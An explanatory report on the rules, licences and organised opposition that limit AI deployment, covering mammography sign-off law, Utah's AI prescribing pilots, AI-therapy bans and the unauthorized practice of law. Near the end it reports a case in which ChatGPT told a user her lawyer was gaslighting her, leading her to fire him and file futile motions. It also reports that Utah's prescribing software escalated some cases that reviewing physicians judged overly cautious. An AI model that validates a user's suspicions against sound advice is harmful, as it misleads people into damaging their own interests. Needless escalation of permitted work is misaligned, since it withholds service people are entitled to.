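# Legal, Regulatory and Professional Barriers to AI Deployment

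## How the law separates what AI can do from what it may do

Barriers to AI deployment are the rules, contracts and organised opposition that stop people from using an AI system for a job, including jobs it can already do well. Professional licences are the most familiar, but others include approval procedures for medical devices and vehicles, liability and insurance, government purchasing rules, union contracts, and local campaigns against data centres. Many of these barriers are older than modern AI. When legislators wrote "physician" or "driver" into a statute, only a person could do the work, and the word now excludes software whether or not anyone intended that.

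US law requires qualified physicians to interpret mammograms, although software can now do much of this work. The requirement is in the U.S. Code's standards for mammography facilities, and the Food and Drug Administration counts physician interpretation as part of quality mammography. *AI Reads First*, by the physician Robin Blackstone (2026), describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which an AI system read the images first. Screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading and no more false alarms. Radiologists still worked on the images, so the results reflect software and doctors working together. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants AI to read every image and radiologists to check only those it flags as abnormal. In March 2026 he told a forum that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took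 on the regulatory challenge, according to *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*, in Radiology Business.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 8526* (2026), would change the federal rule with two short edits. It would add a machine-learning or AI system alongside the physician who interprets the image, and remove the requirement for that physician's signature. The bill needs both edits because, with the first alone, a physician would still have to sign.

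From here on, a *gate* means a rule, contract or organised veto that someone must satisfy before an AI system may act in a given setting. Federal mammography law contains at least two gates, and the New York State regulations Katz was speaking of add more. The *binding gate* is the one that limits deployment at a given moment, so removing any other gate would not expand deployment.

People often disagree about which gate is holding AI back, and sometimes about whether any gate is. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone would immediately injure and kill patients. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. If they are right, a careful hospital would change nothing even if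 Congress passed the bill, because the technology isn't good enough. The Swedish trial can't settle this because it didn't test AI without radiologists. Forecasts on this subject also have a poor record. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon lose their jobs to AI, but their number in the US has since grown, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

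The mammography statute reserves a *legally effective act*, meaning an act that changes rights or duties, such as a prescription, a court filing or a certificate. An AI system may already advise a radiologist on an image, but the advice has no legal force until the radiologist adopts it. A *human sign-off* is a legal or contractual requirement that a person approve or carry out a step that AI could do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. The same robot could be allowed to run unsupervised in a warehouse but not in a care home.

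### Five ways to reserve a role for a person

Will Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, sorts the rules that favour humans by what they reserve.

1. Who may act. An occupational licence reserves a set of acts, the holder's *scope of practice*, to people whom a government has approved. A federal court in North Carolina upheld a state restriction on drone operators, on the ground that their maps and models amounted to surveying without a licence.
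2. Who must be present. US freight trains must carry two crew members, where some European railways run with one.
3. Who decides. Software may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
4. Who controls the machine. Airliners fly largely on automation and must still have a pilot and a copilot.
5. Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

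The categories overlap (the mammography rule belongs under the first, the third and arguably the fifth), but it helps to separate them because each imposes a different burden. A presence rule requires paying a full wage even if the person does nothing all day, and better AI does not reduce that expense. A decision rule requires a person's time for as long as the decision takes. A responsibility rule may take only seconds, but it requires somebody willing to answer for the result, and such a person should become easier to find as the system makes fewer mistakes.

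Rinehart calls the licence the strongest exclusion, since a machine cannot qualify for one. Licensing requirements can also extend to work that nobody had in mind when the state created them. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, described one such case in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). A Tennessee programmer sold schools and hospitals software that recognised the faces of people barred from the premises. The state's board of alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms and told him he needed a licence. Getting one would have taken months, competitors caught up, and the business failed. US states similarly prohibit the *unauthorized practice of law*, which means providing legal services without a lawyer's licence.

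Other jurisdictions have similar rules, but the limits differ. In India, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), AI can draft a company's accounts but only a chartered accountant can certify them. The European Union's AI Act is looser for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but not that a person be present. A regulator will struggle to verify that ability. The same paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans, and 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the habit of accepting the machine's answer. So a person can formally satisfy an oversight rule while adding very little.

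Legislators are still passing laws that limit automation. Rinehart reports that Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-service ones, and that seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' coverage or reimbursement decisions.

### Before use, after harm, and outside the law

Licences, device approvals and purchasing rules apply before anyone uses a system, as does an *authorization to operate*, a US agency's formal acceptance of a computer system's security risk. Their main drawback is delay, since they block safe and dangerous systems alike until someone approves them. Liability applies after harm. A firm may start whenever it likes and pays later if something goes wrong, so it weighs the expected cost of accidents against the gain. In principle, a system that makes fewer errors faces less liability, while a rule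 that only a physician may read a medical image restricts good and bad software equally.

Gates can also be political, as when a strike or a campaign of local opposition halts a deployment that no statute forbids. Political gates often become legal ones, as when a union wins a staffing clause in its contract or a county responds to protests with a *moratorium*, a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving a class of projects. Governments can also loosen gates. One way is *preemption*, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local rules. Another is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator suspends named rules for one firm, for a limited time and under monitoring. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing are the best-known example of a sandbox.

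People also bypass gates. *Shadow use* is using AI at work or in a regulated activity without the required approval. *Regulatory arbitrage* is moving an activity to a place with lighter rules, or changing its form so that lighter rules apply.

### What a required human costs in time

Suppose a task takes a person time T, AI can do a share p of it instantly, and the law requires a human to do the rest. The task now takes (1 − p)T, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − p). If AI does 18 minutes of a 20-minute task and human sign-off takes the other two, p is 0.9 and the work goes at most ten times as fast.

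Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster regulated work can get. If a 20-minute task includes a two-minute sign-off, an AI that does the other 18 minutes of work ten times faster than a person makes the whole task 5.3 times faster. An AI that is a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and an infinitely fast one makes it 10 times faster. Once AI is a hundred times faster, further improvements in its speed add little, while cutting the sign-off to one minute would double the maximum speed-up to 20.

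The form of the rule matters as much as the number of minutes it requires. If the physician had to spend two minutes on only one case in ten, roughly as Katz proposes, the average human time per case would drop to 12 seconds and the ceiling on output per physician would rise to a hundredfold. Because the limit applies per case and per approver, a firm can still expand by hiring more approvers, at added cost. Economists have included the same bottleneck in models of whole economies.

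*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) divides the preparation of a tax return into six steps. One of the language models used as raters judged that AI agents could complete four of them alone, covering 80 percent of the time. The other two still needed a person: talking to the client (12 percent) and authorizing the return (8 percent). These two steps limit the speed-up to fivefold. If only authorization needed a person, the limit would be 12.5-fold, so talking to the client restricts the speed-up more than the legal formality does.

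How long approvals delay deployment depends on whether a firm seeks them in sequence or at the same time. Suppose a product needs three approvals that take 6, 9 and 12 months. A firm that seeks them one after another waits 27 months, and each month cut from any approval shortens the wait by a month. If the firm seeks them all at once, it waits 12 months, as long as the slowest approval takes. Halving the 6-month approval then saves nothing, and halving the 12-month one saves only three months, because the 9-month approval becomes the slowest.

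Firms can't always apply for everything at once, because a hospital may refuse to begin its purchasing review until a device has been approved. When they can, they have to pay for all the applications before learning whether the first will fail.

### Attempts to measure the gap

Studies of how far AI could take over work usually leave the law out. The scoring guide in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), for instance, asks about technical feasibility and sets aside legality, licensing, accountability and cost. Dominski and colleagues asked both questions. They took 19,281 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had a language model split them into 99,157 subtasks. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at four stages of AI development:

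- how much of the time AI could save (A)
- whether AI could finish the subtask alone to a professional standard (B)
- whether a person keeps an advantage, for example through physical presence, trust or legal authority (C)

The raters answered A and B twice, first considering the technology alone and then considering the median employer under economic, regulatory and organizational constraints. Each task's score is the average of A, B and 100 − C, with the subtasks weighted by time.

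| Stage of AI | Capability only | After constraints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 16.1 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Chatbots | 36.1 | 25.5 | 10.6 |
| Reasoning models | 46.6 | 35.0 | 11.6 |
| Agents | 55.4 | 43.6 | 11.8 |

The gap between what AI can do and what it may do more than doubled in points when chatbots arrived and has hardly changed since. As a share of capability, however, it fell from about a third to about a fifth.

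The 11.8-point gap combines the effects of regulation, cost and employers' readiness, so it can't be attributed to the law alone. The models had to start from the technical score and could only keep or lower it, so the gap could not be negative. The capability-only column also reflects some legal limits. Question C already takes people's legal authority into account, and every rater read a description of AI agents that lists work requiring a licence among the things agents cannot replace. Because C is identical in both columns, the whole gap comes from A and B, which must fall by an average of 17.7 points.

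All of these numbers are ratings by language models. The three models used for the published score rank tasks similarly, but a fourth, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave agents an average of 27.3 after constraints, while Anthropic's model gave 47.1. That 19.8-point difference is larger than the gap the ratings were meant to measure.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) used four open-weight models to score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the consequences of failure, from 1 to 5. A risk of 4 (severe litigation) caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, and a risk of 5 (injury or death) sets it to zero. Then 31 human specialists re-rated a sample of 100 activities. Where the models had disagreed most, experts in law, ethics and management rated the average risk at 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. Where the models had agreed,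 the experts rated the risk slightly lower than the models did. The study is useful evidence that people who may be held responsible for a failure see more danger in ambiguous cases. It cannot show how much liability limits automation, because Gao and Huang chose the caps themselves.

### The share of jobs that need a licence

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credentials* page reports that 19.1 percent of US civilian workers had jobs that required a licence in 2023, where a licence means a government agency's grant of legal authority to do the job. Slightly more people hold a licence, at 21.6 percent of the employed in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. *New research shows fewer new professions being licensed*, from the regulators' association CLEAR, draws on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis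 and reports that the share was about 5 percent in the 1950s and has stayed near 22 percent since about 2016. States almost never abolish a licence.

Neither figure gives the share of work that is closed to AI, because licensed people spend much of their day on tasks that need no licence, and many unlicensed jobs are restricted in other ways. The variation across occupations is more informative. Among healthcare practitioners and technicians 71.3 percent hold a licence, and in legal occupations 59.8 percent do, against 8.9 percent in office support and 6.4 percent in computing and mathematics. The two versions of the task score from Dominski and colleagues correlate at 0.97 for AI agents, even though one would expect legal constraints to push medicine and law well down the list. The models seem to have applied something close to a flat discount, which poorly describes rules that vary so much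 between occupations.

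## Medical licences, device approval and AI that prescribes

In the United States, an AI system that treats patients without a doctor is subject to both state and federal rules. States decide who may practise medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices a company may sell. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, and that autumn it let another company's software write new ones for acne. Utah could waive only its own rules, because a state has no power to waive federal law.

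### Why one doctor can satisfy both gates

Most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a briefing by the law firm Quarles. Under these laws, a chatbot can advise patients about their medication but cannot renew their prescriptions.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided the professional can check the basis of the advice and need not rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly or analyses medical images.

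If a physician reviews every recommendation the AI makes, the prescription comes from a licensed prescriber and the software may not need FDA review as a medical device. Without the physician, the developer needs permission from the state and probably from the FDA too.

General-purpose language models fit poorly into the FDA's device review, because the agency reviews each product for a stated use. The maker of software that flags strokes on brain scans can gather scans, ask specialists to label them and count the strokes the software missed. Nobody can build a comparable test set for a model that will discuss any illness with anyone, and such a model may also give different answers to the same question. The most common route to market, 510(k), requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and an open-ended medical chatbot has no obvious predecessor.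 A novel product of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, but its maker still has to define the use.

AI developers often replace their models within months, and a change that could significantly affect a device's safety needs a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, but a company that builds on another developer's model may not know how that model will change.

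The FDA had authorised no generative AI devices for mental health when it consulted outside advisers on them in November 2025. It is unclear whether the agency has since authorised a generative model for any clinical use. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, was still asking in October whether the acne software is a medical device and, if so, whether it had FDA permission before the pilot started.

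This evidence suggests that federal regulation is not what is limiting AI prescribing in Utah, but only because the FDA is choosing not to intervene. The FDA could reverse that choice without a vote in Congress, and a company that hopes to expand nationally has to plan for that.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the company's terms with the state. Despite the title, all the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, including the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces Utah's licensing laws.

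Under the agreement, the Division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, so long as the software only renews prescriptions and the company keeps to the terms. The agreement does not give the software a licence. The Division makes a similar promise about some telehealth rules. It also will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the physician named on a renewal if that physician relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber and never dealt directly with the patient.

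This protection changes what human sign-off means. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that every prescription is issued under an overseeing physician's licence and that professional licensing standards are "untouched". The standards may be unchanged, but the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them against Doctronic's named prescribers. Once the software can send renewals directly to a pharmacy, it makes the decision under the physician's name. In Rinehart's classification, a rule about who decides has become a rule about who bears responsibility. Patients can still sue because the agreement does not affect their legal remedies.

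The proposal attached to the agreement sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a Utah-licensed clinician.
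4. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either authorises a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The last step is escalation, which happens when a case is complex, information conflicts or there are signs of a drug complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see that each renewal came from an AI system. The software may not start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

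The drug list for Doctronic's Utah pilot covers statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers, as well as blood thinners, where a mistake can be dangerous. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and antibiotics for short illnesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of drugs at 191, while the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, puts it at 192.

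In a May 2026 policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memorandum, it proposed that patients on three blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a refill, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. If those drugs need these tests, the list did not exclude every drug that requires monitoring. The office has since removed from the list flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

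### How much the software knows about the patient

The memorandum is mainly about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, any of which could make a renewal unsafe. A full record from the patient's own doctor might show these.

The office argues in its defence that doctors often renew prescriptions without such a record, and that a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. It concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also concedes that long-term records matter most for chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals are meant to treat.

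The office considered requiring every patient either to share records or to accept a free video visit. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record patients' reasons for declining. A strict requirement would have shut out some people with no regular doctor, a group that by one estimate includes 22.1 percent of Utah adults. People in this group would gain most from an easier way to renew a prescription, but an outside reviewer is also least likely to notice when something is wrong with them.

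### When the doctor stops checking first

The signed agreement loosens review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Press accounts, including Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, instead describe the second phase as a 10 percent sample.

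Utah has since made it harder for the pilot to leave phase one. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The original list has at least nine classes of drugs. If the state uses the same classes, the whole list can leave phase one only after physicians have checked at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The change makes sense, because 250 good decisions about statins are weak evidence that the system will handle blood thinners well.

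Even so, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare harms. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24 percent. For a drug that millions of people take, an error rate that high would still mean thousands of serious errors.

### What the five-month results measure

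In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports its percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| Physician agreed | 65.5 |
| Physician wanted more information | 6.5 |
| AI escalated the case | 28 |
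| Physician agreed with escalating | 19.3 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 8.7 |

Reports put physicians' agreement with renewals at either 91 or 97 percent, and both figures are correct. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91 percent of cases. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases, so the second physician agreed with the renewal in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed.

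Reviewing only the disputed cases can raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first physicians approved, they would presumably have questioned some. The 91 percent figure is the better estimate of how often a doctor who reads the case will approve the renewal.

Neither figure is independent evidence of safety, because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an outside evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving its size. If it were 100 cases, 91 agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 84 to 95 percent. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer would probably not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed.

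*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging evidence of how well the software judges the facts it has, but it doesn't show whether anyone failed to collect relevant facts.

The escalation rate limits how much physician time the pilot can save. In phase one, physicians see every request. In phase three, they would still see the 28 of every 100 that are escalated, plus 5 to 10 percent of the other 72, for a total of 32 to 35. If each case took equally long, the same physicians could handle about three times as many requests. Removing every escalation that the reviewers found overly cautious would raise that to roughly four times. After that, reducing the sampling further would save very little.

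The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

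### The licensing board's demand to stop

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each refill is a chance to reassess the patient's dose and check for side effects, and that a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment can spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

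The state refused the next day. The heads of its AI office and licensing division wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that they refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill. They said practising medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch and prompted many changes. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and added in a footnote that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

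The answer was adequate for phase one, but the doctors were mainly worried about what would follow. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected to the eventual goal of renewals without a physician's prior approval. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations. The five-month data have this limitation, because an agreement rate measures whether a doctor would have made the same decision and not what happens to patients afterwards, which is what safety depends on.

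The board's complaint about being left out was also fair. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the programme. Outside clinicians had reviewed the plan, but the board, which licenses Utah's physicians, had not. The state has since set up a working group with the board, to which new proposals go before approval.

Utah's licensing board could not stop the pilot because the legislature had given the power to suspend enforcement to other officials. A board with its own veto might have blocked it. The tighter phase-one rule and the removal of flecainide both followed public criticism, which shows that organised medicine can win closer supervision even when it fails to stop a pilot.

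### Acne prescriptions and the state of the pilots

Nolla Health's acne software makes the initial prescribing decision, whereas a renewal starts from one that a human prescriber has already made. The software examines photographs of the patient's face along with structured clinical data, then picks from a fixed set of topical treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Because it analyses images, it seems less likely than Doctronic's system to qualify for the exemption from device review, even with a doctor checking.

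According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes oversight that loosens in stages. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To leave this stage, a company needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases". Weekly reviews after the fact come next, followed by monthly audits of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

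That last condition is important because 100 cases would be a weak test. A system with a true physician agreement rate of only 92 percent would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Nolla reports agreement on more than 96 percent of recommendations in real cases, which is close enough to the threshold for the number of cases to matter.

A mistaken acne cream will rarely do lasting damage, so this is a sensible place to start, but regulators will learn little about riskier drugs from its success. Utah's other refill pilots include Legion Health's, which covers stable patients on psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, signs of suicidality or mania lead to immediate review by a clinician.

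| Pilot | AI may | Physician approves first | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Phase one, seven months after launch |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Approved, no phase given |
| Nolla Health | Write and renew acne prescriptions | 100 patients | First stage, at launch in autumn 2026 |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Every refill in phase one | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

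In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but according to the latest account of its phase, physicians still approve everything. Its twelve-month term ran out in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state. Phase one's requirement for human sign-off has therefore been the binding constraint on Doctronic, and Utah can remove it one drug group at a time.

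### Licensing a company or authorising a function

When a pilot expires, a state that likes the results has to decide how to regulate the AI from then on. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI that works like a clinician to meet common standards of readiness, as human doctors do. Utah's slides for the licensing board list several long-term models, including a version of this in which the FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division then applies ordinary enforcement.

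The Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, has written a model bill under which a state would license a company as a health-care provider. The bill includes a 90-day default so that a regulator cannot leave an application undecided indefinitely. Bills in Idaho and Iowa failed.

The best argument for the bill is that it would give the regulator a permanent, identifiable party to hold responsible. A licence can carry duties to report errors and hold insurance, and a state can suspend it. A company with a licence would not have to renegotiate a contract for every new task. A deadline also protects applicants from boards of practitioners who might compete with them. Utah's process shows why companies want one. Ten months after Doctronic signed its agreement, physicians were still approving every renewal.

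However, regulators need enough staff to meet deadlines. Utah asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If those arrived together under a 90-day limit, the state would have to decide on one roughly every two days.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, set out a different approach in an October 2026 framework, which would authorise software to perform a specific function but reserve the status of practitioner for humans. A state might, for example, allow software to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs for stable adults, without implying that the software or its maker could treat anything else.

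The argument for authorising AI by function is that it performs unevenly, so permission should cover only the tasks for which there is evidence. A medical licence works for people because somebody who has passed the exams and finished a residency usually has broad competence and knows when to ask for help. Regulators cannot assume the same of software. A system may handle statins correctly and mishandle blood thinners, and a new version may behave differently from the one that passed the test.

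The AMA's members have an interest in keeping the title of practitioner for themselves. The approach would also be slow, because each new use would need its own evidence and approval, even when it differed only slightly from the last. As systems grow more capable, there could be too many separate functions to manage.

For now the AMA's approach fits the evidence better. Utah's pilots already authorise one product for one defined set of tasks, and the separate count for each drug group narrows the permission further. Nobody has yet shown that success in one function predicts success in another. If later pilots showed that, much of the case against a broader licence would no longer hold. The two approaches could also be combined by licensing a company but still requiring permission for each function.

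### State bans on AI therapy

Some states have instead banned AI therapy. Counts of these states vary because definitions of a ban differ. A ban in the strict sense forbids companies to offer AI that delivers therapy, even if the product is clearly labelled as AI. Illinois and Nevada passed such bans in 2025. Illinois still lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients.

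A looser definition of a ban includes laws about how a product presents itself. Since January 2026, California has forbidden AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The loosest definition adds disclosure rules. Utah's 2025 law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose what they are and limits the use of personal information. A count of all these laws will be higher than a count of strict bans and will include states that chose to allow AI therapy under conditions.

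California's legislature later passed SB 903, another bill on AI in mental health care, but the governor vetoed it. The existing rule on presentation stayed in place.

There is a reasonable case for regulating therapy more strictly than prescription refills. A prescription is a single recorded act, so a physician can check it before it takes effect and a regulator can count how often physicians disagree with the AI. Therapy is a long conversation, and harm may come from how the system responds at one difficult moment after dozens of sessions. There is also no pharmacist to check the advice before it reaches the patient. Utah's phased design would be hard to apply to therapy, because a clinician who reviewed every reply in advance would in effect be conducting the session.

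A strict ban applies most clearly to products designed and sold as therapy, whose developers have some reason to involve clinicians and build in escalation. People can still confide in general-purpose chatbots. Where human therapists are scarce, a ban may therefore remove the more carefully designed product and leave patients with the general one.

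## The lawyers' monopoly and AI legal advice

Law has no counterpart to the FDA. According to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), a company can sell legal software without federal approval, so the main barrier is the rule against the unauthorized practice of law, which every US jurisdiction has.

Restrictions on who may practise law are newer than the profession. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Other states, including Illinois, already required a licence. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces the restrictions to a worry about untrained people representing others in court. From the late 1800s, lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them. Illinois addresses the first problem with the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, and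 the second with a 1917 act that bans corporations from providing legal services.

### What counts as practising law

The definition of the practice of law is very broad. Nippon Life (2026), an insurer suing OpenAI, quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's definition, which covers preparing court papers, managing a case for a client, drafting legal instruments of all kinds and, in general, advising clients on anything connected with the law. Read literally, that includes advice that bankers and accountants give customers every day. Walters (2024) titles one section of *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI* "Nobody Knows What Constitutes the 'Practice of Law'".

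Enforcement varies by state too. In Illinois, practising without a licence is contempt of court. Ohio's Supreme Court has a board for unauthorized practice, which hosted the *2024 Unauthorized Practice of Law Seminar*. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions*, AI companies work in a legal grey zone because states differ in both what they prohibit and how they enforce it.

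IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, found that the rules often deter legal aid groups, courts and entrepreneurs who want to serve people without lawyers. General chatbots answer legal questions for anyone who asks, and the rules have not deterred their makers. As with therapy, the rules burden purpose-built products most.

### Where a chatbot crosses the line

Anyone may give legal information, but only a lawyer may give legal advice. In the ABA Journal, the Tennessee lawyer Lucian Pera uses this distinction to argue that AI does not practise law. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, disagrees in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. He thinks software moves from information to advice when it goes beyond comparing general information and draws a legal conclusion about one person's situation.

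Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "My landlord gave me a notice to pay or leave, but I paid yesterday. Do I have to go?" The chatbot could explain what the notice is, mention that many states let tenants stay if they pay everything they owe before the deadline, and link to the court's form and a legal aid office. A courthouse leaflet could contain all of that. The chatbot could also read the notice, conclude that yesterday's payment was enough, tell the tenant to stay, and draft a response to file by Friday. A lawyer who did this would be giving legal advice, and an unlicensed person who did it for a client would probably be breaking the law.

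The tenant might do the same thing in either case. The tailored answer adds a judgement that no important fact is missing, such as whether the payment covered the late fees, and an untrained adviser is most likely to get that judgement wrong. The tailored answer is also more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to offer it.

A Texas court ruled that Parsons Technology had broken the state's ban on the unauthorized practice of law by selling software with legal forms and instructions. While the company's appeal was pending, the legislature excluded software from the definition of practising law, as long as the product carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for an attorney. That exclusion might also protect a chatbot that gives tailored answers, although the legislators were thinking about forms.

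### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence. The lawsuit is among the first of its kind against an AI company. Most of what follows is Nippon's account of the facts.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. In 2019 the insurer, Nippon Life, approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it had decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means she could not bring it again.

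A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. On 13 February 2025 the court refused to reopen the case because second thoughts were "not a valid reason".

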